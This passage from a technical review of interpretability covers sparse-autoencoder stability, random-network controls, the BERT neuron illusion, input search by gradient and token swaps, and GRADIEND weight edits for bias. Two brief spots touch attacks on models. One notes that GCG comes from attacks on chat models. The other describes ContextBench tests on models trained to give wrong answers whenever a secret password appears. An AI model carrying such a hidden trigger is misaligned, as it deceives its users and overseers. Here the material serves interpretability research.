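Here $e_j^{(k)}$ is the direction of latent $j$ in dictionary $k$, and the expression after the sum is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A latent counts as stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the dictionaries and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The last two columns give the shares of stable and unstable latents. Explained variance is the fraction of the variation in hidden states that the dictionary reproduces.

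| SAE design | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable (%) | Unstable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0 | 0.3 |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6 | 2.8 |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0 | 3.4 |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2 | 9.8 |

The designs that reconstruct hidden states best are also the least repeatable. Longer training did not solve this, as about 8% of the TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

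Unstable latents matter less than their number suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effect of removing stable latents with that of removing four times as many unstable ones, since unstable latents activate less often. Removing the unstable ones harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less. Explanations of unstable latents also tended to describe superficial patterns, and 38.9% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11.3% for stable latents.

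A dictionary's latents can vary between training runs even when they describe real structure in the model. Suppose a model uses a plane in which hidden states point in every direction equally often. Three directions at equal angles describe the plane well, but so do the same three turned by 40 degrees, and the starting weights determine which set training finds. The directions then differ between runs but span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. SAEs nearly always found the 80 features that were not confined to a shared plane, but each of the 20 that were reappeared in only about a quarter of the dictionaries. In GPT-2, too, the unstable latents spanned a similar space from seed to seed. In such cases, the subspace is a better unit of description than any one latent in it.

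The proportion of features that dictionaries share across seeds depends on which features are compared. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranked features and compared the top 50 across seeds. In GPT-2, standard TopK dictionaries shared 5.8% of these features, while a modified design shared 79.1%. Across all features, the two designs hardly differed (46.5% and 44.0%). With ReLU and a penalty, both designs shared 99% of the top 50. Low overlap among top-ranked features can therefore come from the dictionary rather than the model.

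Comparing two separately trained models adds another difficulty, because each can arrange the same information along different axes. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained an SAE on one copy of Pythia-70M and applied it to copies trained from other seeds. It reconstructed their hidden states worse than a constant average would. McCann then looked for the rotation $R$ that best matched the states $H_2$ of the second model to the states $H_1$ of the first on the same texts:

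$$\min_R \|H_1 - H_2 R\|^2 \quad \text{with} \quad R^\top R = I$$

After this rotation, the explained variance came within 0.025 of its value on the first model. The two models therefore had largely the same features, but along different axes. Researchers cannot reuse a dictionary or probe direction from one BERT unchanged on a BERT trained from another seed, even if the two make the same predictions.

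McCann reports that the dictionaries' directions already matched closely before the rotation, with an average best cosine above 0.9, but also that the rotation looks random. These findings are hard to reconcile, because a random rotation in 512 dimensions should leave hardly any similarity. The SAEs may have started from the same weights and kept some of the resemblance. Paulo and Belrose describe this problem in another collection of SAEs, whose developers used one seed for all of them. The result of applying the dictionary to the other model's states is more convincing because it does not depend on comparing directions.

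Another approach is to train one dictionary on several models together. In July 2026, Váradi and Kmetty presented such a dictionary for ten BERT models. Joint training gives each latent the same number in every model, so researchers don't have to match latents afterwards. It also guarantees some agreement between the models, because it forces them to share one list of latents. A fair test would be to learn the dictionary on some texts and check on others whether a latent responds to the same words in all ten models. Researchers would also need to repeat the training from another seed, because a joint dictionary can depend on its starting weights too.

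### Good scores on random networks

An SAE's latents are too numerous to interpret by hand, so researchers often have a language model write a short explanation of each. They then score each explanation by how well a language model can use it to predict where the latent is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether high scores require a trained network. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights.

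In many settings, explanation scores and reconstruction quality were similar for random and trained models, especially for larger models. In a control that gave each token a new random vector at each occurrence, the explanation scores fell to around chance. The scores therefore depend on a token having a consistent vector, but they don't require the network to have learned anything.

A transformer with random weights still gives every word a recognisable vector and mixes it with others in a fixed way. An SAE latent can therefore pick out a single word, and "active on the word *keys*" accurately explains that latent. Heap and colleagues found evidence of this by measuring how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread was usually small in random models and did not grow with depth, whereas in trained models it grew from layer to layer, as expected if later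 layers represent more abstract properties.

They also suggest that random networks may preserve superposition already in their input. In a small simulation, they compressed three sparse features into two dimensions, passed them through a random network, and recovered three sparse outputs. It is still unclear whether this explains the results for real transformers.

The random control and the seed test complement each other. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, explanation scores could still be high, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. Measuring stability therefore revealed a problem that the explanation scores did not. But a stable latent doesn't prove that the model has learned something, since any consistent property of the input, including a word's identity, could produce one. Both experiments used decoders, but the problem should also affect BERT, because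 an untrained encoder also gives each word a recognisable vector.

### Protein encoders and an outside standard

Proteins are a better test of a model's features than ordinary text, because biologists have annotated many proteins by experiment and comparison, while text has no independent list of the features a model ought to have. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and ESM-2 is an encoder trained to predict hidden amino acids, just as BERT is trained to predict hidden words.

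In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on all six layers of a small ESM-2 model, expanding its 320-dimensional hidden states to more than 10,000 latents. They then compared the latents' activations with 433 annotations from the protein database Swiss-Prot, such as binding sites and structural domains.

The usual measures of accuracy would undervalue precise features. One latent responded to just two positions in a type of enzyme domain that is hundreds of amino acids long. All of its activations fell inside such domains, so its precision was 1, but it covered only 1.1% of their amino acids. The ordinary F1 score would be

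$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.011}{1 + 0.011} = 0.02$$

Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the latent was active anywhere in it. The latent was active in all 45 domains in the test set, which raises its F1 score to 1. This criterion is reasonable for finding domains, but a high score does not show that a latent is active throughout a domain.

With a threshold of 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins, up to 2,548 latents per layer matched an annotation, compared with at most 46 neurons. The latents covered 143 different annotations and the neurons 15. The raw counts of matches overstate the latents' advantage, since an SAE has over 30 times as many latents as a layer has neurons. At best, about 25% of latents and 14% of neurons matched. The wider range of annotations is more impressive, though having more candidates also gives more chances to match. The "neurons" here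 are the numbers in the hidden state, while Cammarata's argument concerns neurons inside feed-forward blocks, so this result does not count against it.

The random control was more informative here than for text. With randomised weights, no latent matched any biological annotation, but hundreds matched single types of amino acid. An amino acid's type is part of the input, like a word's identity, while a binding site depends on the surrounding chain. The control therefore separates what ESM-2 learned from what an SAE can extract from any network. Researchers could apply the same approach to text encoders by scoring latents on properties that depend on context, such as a word's grammatical role, and reporting word identity separately.

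Most latents did not match any annotation. Some of these may represent biology that the database lacks, and Simon and Zou use such cases to suggest missing annotations. Others may be meaningless, and only new experiments could tell the two apart. A latent can also match an annotation without the model using it, so they changed the activations of selected latents and found that predictions changed at other positions in the protein too.

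*Sparse Autoencoders Find Causal, Lineage-Specific Context Features in Chromatin Foundation Models* also combined annotation with intervention, using EpiBERT, a model of how DNA is packaged in cells. It found latents that distinguish cells grown in a laboratory from cells in living tissue, 57 in an early layer and 215 in a late one, and linked them to proteins that control how cell types develop. Removing the selected latents had a large effect on the output. Pushing the hidden states from one condition towards the other closed only 11.2% of the gap between the model's predictions for the two, though this was 4.5 times the effect of a random direction.

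## Finding the inputs that drive a neuron or feature

To learn what a neuron or a sparse-autoencoder latent responds to, researchers look for inputs that activate it strongly. They can run the model over a large collection of texts and read the strongest examples, or construct a new text to maximize the activation. Searching a collection turns up only real text, but the collection may not contain the most revealing input. Constructing a text removes that limit, but it can also produce strings that the model would never receive in use.

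### An illusion in BERT's strongest examples

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested the first approach on the final [CLS] state of BERT-base. They treated each of its 768 numbers as a neuron and ranked 624,712 sentences by activation. The sentences came from four datasets: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

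The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly followed a different pattern in each dataset. On Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they began with a date and then described a historical event. In the novels, a character took an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have found a clear pattern and drawn the wrong conclusion about the neuron.

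To find out how common this is, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They did not know whether a set contained top examples or random sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern (%) | Only one did (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80 | 8 |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82 | 18 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14 | 38 |

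Across the four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern among the top examples is no evidence that the model uses a direction as a unit.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. One is that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's space, and a linear classifier could tell the datasets apart with high accuracy. Another is that similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to share a topic. Suppose questions about songs lie near (3, 5) and questions about recipes near (1, 5), while Wikipedia sentences about battles lie near (3, −5) and those about villages near (1, −5). If we rank each dataset by the first number, the top questions are about songs and the top Wikipedia sentences are about battles, but the first number is 3 for both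 topics, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

The third cause is that the annotators differed widely in how readily they saw patterns, with one reporting 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6. A few odd sentences also took many of the top places. On Quora, the 1% of sentences farthest from the others took 48% of those places, but the illusion remained when Bolukbasi and colleagues left these sentences out.

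Some directions do have a stable meaning. For each neuron, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, also far more than expected by chance. Looking at the ten sentences that activate a neuron most strongly is a poor way to find such directions, because a sentence has many properties and its neighbours share most of them.

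The experiment used the final [CLS] state, which Devlin and colleagues had warned is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at layers 2 and 7 only informally, and the states of ordinary tokens may be easier to interpret. Still, comparing top examples from several datasets takes little effort and would have immediately revealed the problem with neuron 221.

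Another check is to test the description on new sentences. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a language model wrote 40 sentences that fitted a description of what activates a neuron in the decoder Gemma-2-2B-it, and 40 neutral ones. The description passed if the sentences that fitted it produced reliably higher peak activations. This test catches wrong descriptions but not incomplete ones. For example, questions about songs might well activate neuron 221 more than neutral sentences do, and the description "song meanings" would then pass although it leaves out the dates.

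### Constructing an input by gradient ascent

Activation maximisation searches for the input $x$ that gives a chosen unit the highest activation $a(x)$. The model's weights stay fixed, and the program repeatedly changes the input in the direction that raises the activation fastest:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. If the gradient for one pixel of an image is 2 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the pixel's value goes up by 0.2.

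This works for images because every pixel can change slightly and the result is still an image, but an unconstrained search usually produces noise. *SALVE* (2025) applies the method to an image model and subtracts penalties for large pixel values and for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. It also randomly transforms the image before each step so that the activation cannot depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.

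A constructed image can correct an impression formed from real ones. *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization* (2024) describes a unit that seems to detect clouds against the sky, judging by the photographs that activate it most strongly. The constructed image shows a fluffy texture, which fits both the clouds and the ropes among the unit's other examples.

Text can't be changed gradually the way an image can. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, point out that a pixel can shift slowly from green to red, but nothing between the words "green" and "red" makes sense. Gradient ascent can instead adjust the input vectors, which attribution methods also work on. But BERT has only about 30,000 token vectors, and the point with the highest activation may be far from all of them.

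### Getting back to real words

The simplest remedy is to optimise the vectors freely and then replace each with the nearest word, but the replacement can greatly reduce the activation. Suppose a unit's activation is $e_1 e_2$, the product of the two numbers in a word's vector, and the only words nearby are at (5, 0) and (0, 5). Starting from (1, 1), gradient ascent moves along the diagonal and reaches an activation of 25 at (5, 5). Replacing this vector with either word reduces the activation to zero.

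Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, found that input vectors optimised to activate a neuron did not closely match real words. They used a small model trained on image captions, made up of two recurrent networks, one predicting the next word and the other predicting features of the image. The optimised vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest word, and these nearest words activated the target neurons less than the best examples from the captions did.

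Their alternative was to feed the model a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary and gradually force the mixture towards a single word. If $p_v$ is the weight of word $v$, the Gumbel-softmax method replaces it with

$$\tilde{p}_v = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_v + g_v)/\tau\big)}{\sum_u \exp\big((\log p_u + g_u)/\tau\big)}$$

where $g_v$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a temperature that falls during the search. Take three words with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and leave out the noise. At $\tau = 1$ the weights stay as they are, and at $\tau = 0.1$ they become 0.994, 0.006 and 0.0001. The noise gives less likely words a chance to come out on top, in proportion to their weights $p_v$.

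With this method, Poerner and colleagues reached significantly higher activations than the best examples from the captions. For a neuron that predicts the word "race", the best caption fragment described a horse at a finish line and had an activation of 9.45. The constructed fragment reached 13.32 and contained words for both horses and motorcycles, whereas the captions had revealed only horse racing.

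A third method never leaves real words. It starts with a text and replaces one token at a time, using the gradient to guess which replacements are worth trying. If $e$ is the vector of the current token and $e'$ that of a candidate, the predicted gain is

$$a(e') - a(e) \approx \nabla a(e) \cdot (e' - e)$$

Suppose the current vector is (0, 0) and the gradient there is (2, −1). A candidate at (1, 0) has a predicted gain of 2 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 2. A candidate at (0.5, −2) has a predicted gain of 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 3, so it looks better.

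The prediction assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way to the new word, so the program must run the model on both candidates. If the true activation is $2e_1 - e_2 - e_2^2$, which has the gradient (2, −1) at the starting point, the first candidate raises the activation by 2, while the second lowers it by 1. The program therefore keeps the candidate at (1, 0).

With BERT's vocabulary, a ten-token text has about 300,000 possible single-token replacements, and one backward pass estimates the gain from each, which saves a lot of computation. The best-known method that uses this estimate is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which comes from research on attacks against chat models.

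The gradient's predictions are rough. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) examined them for 50 sparse-autoencoder latents of the decoder Gemma 2 2B. Among the tokens the gradient ranked highest, those that raised the activation were spread almost evenly over the ranks, although the largest gains were more common near the top. Many good replacements also had poor predictions. The search is also sensitive to chance. When it was repeated from the same starting text, the final activations typically differed by a fifth of the highest activation found in real text.

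### Two attempts on BERT

Bäuerle and Wexler applied the Gumbel-softmax method to neurons in BERT. They began with one of the ten sentences in a corpus that activated the neuron most, and left [CLS] and [SEP] unchanged. Because the search could replace any other word, it should have ended with a higher activation than the original sentence. In one successful run the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but often the search didn't get back to the original sentence's activation. Changing only one word worked more often, though not reliably.

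A search over mixtures of tokens can miss the best single token, because a token that contributes little to a mixture may still be the best choice on its own. When only one word can change, this can be checked by trying every token in the vocabulary. In one sentence, the best word was "hands", but the search gave it a very low weight early on and could not recover it as the temperature fell. The search ended with the word pieces "##pile", "##gas" and "##gles", none of which activated the neuron strongly.

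In another sentence, "for" produced a high activation, but the words with the most similar vectors did not, and none of them ranked among the thirty words with the highest activations. Gradient ascent relies on the activation rising as the input approaches a high-activation word, and here it probably rose little.

Bäuerle and Wexler had more success when they tried to recover a sentence from the hidden states of a whole layer. They started with random words and minimised the difference from the stored states. They could reconstruct more of the sentence from early layers than from late ones. In some layers, related words replaced the originals, such as "interests" for "duties" and "venues" for "sites", while seemingly random words replaced "for", "and" and commas. One likely reason for the better results is that a layer supplies 768 target values for each token, which constrain the words far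 more than a single activation does.

Bäuerle and Wexler also shifted the state of a pronoun from female towards male before the reconstruction. The search then changed "her" elsewhere in the sentence to "his", although the state at that position had stayed the same. However, they say that none of their experiments was fully reproducible.

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, dropped the requirement that the final input be a real word. In their method, feature textualization, they optimise a free vector and then check which words it resembles. They applied it to 924 neurons, 77 from each layer of BERT-base, where a neuron is one of the 768 numbers that a feed-forward block outputs. The text was a single token between [CLS] and [SEP]. For comparison, they also tried every vocabulary entry as that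 token.

The optimised vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best real words produced only 1.28. The average cosine similarity between an optimised vector and its nearest word was 0.124. In the same space, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit", so the optimised vectors were barely related to even their nearest words. For 99.7% of the neurons, the word nearest to the optimised vector was not the word that activated the neuron most.

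Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons in BERT do not encode words, and that explaining a neuron by its strongest word is unfaithful because words reach only 3% of the possible activation. The second conclusion does not follow, because BERT never receives the vectors that produce the maximum activation when it processes text, and a neuron's response to them may be unrelated to its function. Baeumel and colleagues mention that these vectors may be adversarial inputs, which exploit quirks of the network. The low activation for words is also weak evidence against interpreting single neurons, because a one-word text cannot activate a neuron that detects a phrase or a grammatical relation.

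They then optimised vectors for groups of neurons. For each of 100 words, they selected the neurons that the word activated most strongly relative to each neuron's maximum, and optimised a vector to maximise the group's average activation. The table shows how often the word nearest to the optimised vector was the original word.

| Neurons in the group | Original word is nearest (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
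| 100 | 48 |
| 250 | 67 |
| 450 | 65 |

They suggest that BERT may encode a word in a cluster of 250 to 450 neurons. But they used the word to choose the neurons, so the result mainly shows that a few hundred activations are enough to identify the word. That agrees with Bäuerle and Wexler's reconstructions. Gradient search on BERT can find words when the target contains enough information about them, but a single neuron evidently contains too little.

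### Trading activation against fluency

Later work moved to decoders and to token swaps. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, added a penalty for unnatural text. If $t$ is a text of $n$ tokens, their search maximises

$$L_\lambda(t) = a(t) - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log P(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

The average after $\lambda$ is the text's cross-entropy, which is high when a language model assigns the tokens low probability. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much fluency matters.

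No single value of $\lambda$ suits every neuron, so the method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), uses eight values at once and keeps the best text for each. In every round, it makes 32 variants of each text by swapping one token for another with a high predicted gain. It then runs the model on all 256 variants and selects the best text for each $\lambda$. Every 30 rounds, it discards all but one text, which helps it escape local optima.

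One neuron in layer 10 of the decoder Pythia-12B responds to phrases that introduce examples. A fairly natural text ending in "so for example" had an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48. A garbled one, with "example" after a string of fragments and symbols, had an activation of 10.16 and a cross-entropy of 8.16. If the score is activation minus $\lambda$ times cross-entropy, the garbled text scores higher with $\lambda = 0.1$ (9.34 to 6.99), and the natural one scores higher with $\lambda = 1$ (3.86 to 2.00).

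The search also found that the neuron responds to the misspelling "exmaple" and to combinations such as "ie for example", which would be hard to find in a corpus. The combinations suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases. But this description holds only for activations above about 5, because many unrelated texts produce lower ones. A neuron in layer 3 remained hard to interpret even from the texts that activated it most. Over 60 runs on the "example" neuron, the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

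Much of EPO's advantage over corpus search comes from unusual text. For random directions in Pythia's hidden states, EPO reached higher values than a scan of 100 million tokens. When Thompson and colleagues excluded texts with a cross-entropy of 6 or more, roughly the upper limit for natural text of this length, the scan reached slightly higher values than EPO.

EPO also needs a separate run for each neuron, while a single pass over a corpus covers all of them. One run on Pythia-12B took about 200 seconds on one GPU. At that speed, running EPO on all 36,864 feed-forward neurons in BERT-base would take about 85 days, though it should be much faster because BERT-base is about a hundred times smaller.

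Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) built *ContextBench*, a benchmark for methods of this kind. One part contains 205 sparse-autoencoder latents from Gemma and Llama models. To exclude gibberish and simple repetition, they counted only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Within that range, EPO produced higher activations than the strongest corpus examples for 95.1% of the latents, and higher activations than texts written by GPT-4o for 97.3%.

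The upper limit of 9 is generous. Natural text in Thompson and colleagues' data averaged 3.7 and rarely went above 5.9, although this was measured with a different model. EPO lost its advantage over a corpus scan under their stricter limit, so the 95.1% may partly reflect text that few readers would call fluent.

Some of the results are still useful. For one latent, the corpus examples suggested recent celebrities, but names of famous people from the past activated it more. For another, the published description was misleading, and the search showed that the latent mostly responds to the number "1".

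Graham and colleagues also improved EPO by having a second model rewrite parts of its texts every 15 rounds. Their method keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations and a random selection of the others, and the second model fills in the rest. This version beat plain EPO on 60% of the latents and lost on 37%. The second model, LLaDA, attends in both directions and learned to restore masked tokens, much as BERT did. The search therefore already uses a masked model to keep its texts fluent, though it targets a decoder.

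Swapping one token at a time remains a weakness of EPO. Graham and colleagues tested this with models trained to give wrong answers whenever a secret password appears. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and never recovered a longer one, presumably because changing one token doesn't help until the others are right. For the same reason, the search could miss the inputs that activate a feature requiring several words together.

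It is less clear that fluency makes the results easier to interpret. Cardoso and colleagues asked three raters to judge how clearly constructed texts revealed the pattern behind each of 60 latents. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG did not improve the ratings, and stronger penalties lowered the activations. Texts with higher activations tended to be rated clearer (correlation 0.65), even when they were not fluent. The group's own method, ADAPT, which combines token swaps with words the model predicts, was rated higher than GCG with or without the penalty. One rater was an author of the study, and the raters saw a description of each latent, so they were recognising a known pattern rather than discovering one. Fluent text also shows how the latent behaves on text the model might really receive, an advantage these ratings do not measure.

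### Bringing the search back to encoders

Nobody seems to have published a version of these later methods for the neurons or latents of a text encoder. Thompson and colleagues worked with Pythia, and Cardoso and colleagues only with Gemma 2 2B. *DEXTER* (2025) comes close, since it uses gradients to choose words that pass through a text encoder, but the neurons it maximises belong to an image classifier. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) examines neurons in BERT, but with probes and activation patching.

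The swap rule works unchanged on BERT, because BERT also looks up its tokens in a table of vectors, but the target has to be chosen differently. Cardoso and colleagues measured each latent at the last token, whose state in a decoder reflects the whole text. In an encoder, every token's state reflects the whole text, so a researcher has to choose whether to measure the latent at a fixed word, at [CLS] or at whichever position gives the highest value.

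Tools that describe the results need the same adjustment. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses language models to explain neurons in decoders, and it tells those models that an activation can depend only on earlier words. In BERT, a neuron's activation at "keys" can also depend on the verb that follows.

Fluency is the harder part, because BERT does not predict a text from left to right. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, offer a substitute called the pseudo-log-likelihood. It masks each token in turn and adds up the log probabilities that the model gives to the originals:

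$$\text{PLL}(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid t_{\setminus i})$$

where $t_{\setminus i}$ is the text with token $i$ masked. If the four tokens of a text have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the sum is −4.16. Dividing by −4 gives 1.04, which could take the place of the cross-entropy in EPO. This score is a reasonable measure of whether a sentence is acceptable English. On BLiMP, a test with pairs of correct and incorrect sentences, scores from masked models picked the correct sentence up to 3.9 percentage points more often than GPT-2's probabilities did.

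The main drawback is the extra computation. A decoder can provide the activation and the cross-entropy in the same run, but BERT needs an extra run for every token. With 256 variants of 12 tokens each, that makes 3,072 extra runs per round. *llm-jp-modernbert* (2025), a paper on a Japanese ModernBERT, estimates the score of long texts from 100 randomly chosen positions. Using three positions per variant here would cut the extra runs to 768 but make the score noisier.

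Salazar and colleagues propose training a copy of the model to predict the full score from [CLS] in a single run. That would be the fastest option, but the search might find strange texts for which the prediction is far too high. Computing the full score for the few best texts in each round could guard against this.

The original score is also too high for words that the tokeniser splits, as Kauf and Ivanova (2023) show in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*. BERT's tokeniser can divide "souvenir" into "so", "##uven" and "##ir", and each piece is easy to guess from the other two, even where the whole word is surprising. A search that rewards this score could therefore fill a text with rare words. Kauf and Ivanova's correction masks the later pieces of the word together with the piece being scored. It also raised RoBERTa-base's result on BLiMP from 85.4% to 86.7%.

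The correction doesn't help with repeated words. In "quite quite quite", an encoder can easily predict every copy from its neighbours, including the first, which a decoder would have to predict without the later ones. A search on an encoder would probably need a separate penalty for repetition, or a decoder to score fluency. Thompson and colleagues' method allows a second model if it has the same vocabulary, because the gradient of the penalty must reach the same tokens. The second model could have a different vocabulary if the program used the penalty only to choose among finished variants.

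The BERT classifiers that Bastings and colleagues trained on planted tokens would be a good first test, because the inputs that determine their output are known. A search that maximises the score of one class should recover the planted tokens. The rule in which the order of two tokens decides the class would be especially informative, since swapping one token at a time may have trouble finding a pattern that depends on both.

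## Learning features from gradients inside the model

Targeted methods start from a property the researcher chooses, such as gender. The researcher picks a contrast that expresses it, such as "she" against "he", and uses gradients to find a direction in the model's weights or hidden states that would move its output from one word to the other while the input text stays fixed. With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher has to search through thousands of latents for one that fits the property. Gradient search over inputs changes the text instead of the model.

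### From two gradients to one direction

Drechsel and Herbold (2025) introduced GRADIEND, a method that learns such a direction in a model's weights. The name is short for "gradient encoder decoder", where the encoder and decoder are the two halves of an additional network, not types of language model.

In the sentence "Alice explained the vision as best [MASK] could", the hidden word is "she". A program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight twice, once with "she" as the correct answer and once with "he", and subtracts:

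$$\Delta = g_{\text{she}} - g_{\text{he}}$$

Suppose the model has only two weights, with gradients of (0.8, 0.1) for "she" and (−0.6, 0.1) for "he". The difference is (1.4, 0). The first weight affects the choice between the two pronouns. The second has the same gradient for both, perhaps because it affects how likely any pronoun is at this position, so its gradients cancel out. In a sentence about Bob, "he" is correct, so the difference is the gradient for "he" minus the gradient for "she".

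The additional network receives the gradient $g$ for the correct word, compresses it into a single number $h$ (not a hidden state here), and tries to reconstruct the difference from it:

$$h = \tanh(W_e^\top g + b_e), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = h\,W_d + b_d$$

Training minimises the squared error between $\hat{\Delta}$ and $\Delta$. $W_e$, $W_d$ and $b_d$ each contain one number for every weight of the language model that the method covers, so the network for BERT-base has over 300 million parameters. Because everything that varies between examples has to pass through $h$, training tends to push it towards +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The decoder's output is a direction in the space of weights, and adding it changes the model permanently:

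$$W' = W + \alpha\,(h\,W_d + b_d)$$

The user chooses $h$ and the step size $\alpha$. Drechsel and Herbold left out the prediction head so that the edit would affect the model itself and not only its final word prediction.

The gender data are 27,031 sentences from novels, each with a first name as the only clue to the pronoun. Drechsel and Herbold kept a sentence only if BERT predicted the right pronoun for each of 100 test names. For race and religion, they used Wikipedia sentences, which they filtered less carefully, and swapped words such as "church", "synagogue" and "mosque".

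### What the single number separates

They tested seven models on seven pairs of classes, one for gender and three each for race and religion. The table gives the average correlation between $h$ and the label, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | The two trained classes only | With neutral examples, labelled 0 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.982 | 0.884 |
| BERT-large | 0.967 | 0.890 |
| DistilBERT | 0.989 | 0.891 |
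| RoBERTa | 0.981 | 0.892 |
| GPT-2 | 0.987 | 0.935 |
| LLaMA | 0.880 | 0.800 |
| LLaMA-Instruct | 0.870 | 0.741 |

Drechsel and Herbold attribute LLaMA's lower scores to its tokeniser, which splits many of the words for race and religion into several tokens. For decoders, the method uses only the first of these tokens. The gender results support this explanation, since "he" and "she" are single tokens in LLaMA and its correlation for them was 0.993.

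The first column is weaker evidence than it looks because the target word enters the gradient through the loss, so the gradients for "she" and "he" differ in any network, even an untrained one. Including neutral words makes the test harder and lowered BERT-base's correlation on gender from 0.957 to 0.713. Training can also fail. Drechsel and Herbold trained each gender network three times and kept the run that best separated the classes on validation data. One of BERT-base's three runs reached a correlation of only 0.076 when neutral words were included.

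A more informative test used Wikipedia texts and word pairs that were absent from training, such as "woman" and "man" or "mother" and "father". In BERT-base, BERT-large and DistilBERT, $h$ still separated these pairs, though less clearly than the pronouns. In RoBERTa, $h$ responded only to "she" and "he", despite a correlation of 1.000 on the training pair. A high correlation on the training pair is therefore not enough to show that $h$ represents gender beyond those two pronouns.

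### What the weight edits change

To test the decoder, Drechsel and Herbold tried 240 combinations of $h$ and $\alpha$ for each model. They measured how much probability the edited model gave to female and male first names in 500 stereotyped sentences, such as "My friend, [MASK], loves taking care of babies". They also measured accuracy on masked words in neutral text. These are the versions of BERT-base that scored best for each goal:

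| Version of BERT-base | Female names (%) | Male names (%) | Neutral words right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.3 | 53.8 | 49.6 |
| Balanced | 42.4 | 49.4 | 49.1 |
| Pushed towards female | 94.8 | 3.4 | 49.0 |
| Pushed towards male | 3.1 | 94.0 | 49.0 |

The large shifts are impressive because training used only pronouns, while the test used names, and because general accuracy hardly changed. The edits worked less well on GPT-2. Its "male" version raised the probability of male names from 8.9% to 13.0%, but it raised the probability of female names even more, from 2.8% to 12.3%.

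Making BERT-base less biased was harder than making it more biased. On StereoSet, where an unbiased model would choose the stereotyped answer 50% of the time, balancing lowered this rate from 61.2% to 60.5%, a change well within the margin of error. Across all seven models, Drechsel and Herbold ranked each method on StereoSet and a second bias test from 0 (most biased) to 1 (least). The average was 0.17 for the original models, 0.46 for the balanced versions, 0.67 for nullspace projection, and 0.88 for both methods together. On average, balancing lowered StereoSet's language score by 0.7 points and left the GLUE score unchanged.

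These ranks can evidently improve without a reduction in bias, since the versions designed to be strongly female- or male-biased also scored better than the originals (0.36 and 0.32). The results for race were worse. The Asian/White edit improved the average rank from 0.44 to 0.58 but lowered the language score by 5.5 points, and the Black/White edit lowered the rank to 0.36. Drechsel and Herbold attribute this to noisier training data and to each edit covering only two of the three groups.

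### Separable gradients in a model that ignores names

The main objection to this approach is that a direction can separate two chosen classes without being a feature the model uses. A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose it computes

$$f = wx + b$$

where $x$ is +1 for a female name and −1 for a male one, and gives "she" a probability of $\sigma(f)$. Both weights are zero, so the model ignores the name and gives each pronoun a probability of 0.5. The gradients with respect to $(w, b)$ are nevertheless easy to tell apart:

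| Name in the sentence | Gradient for the correct pronoun | Gradient for the other pronoun | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−1, −1) |
| Bob | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 1) |

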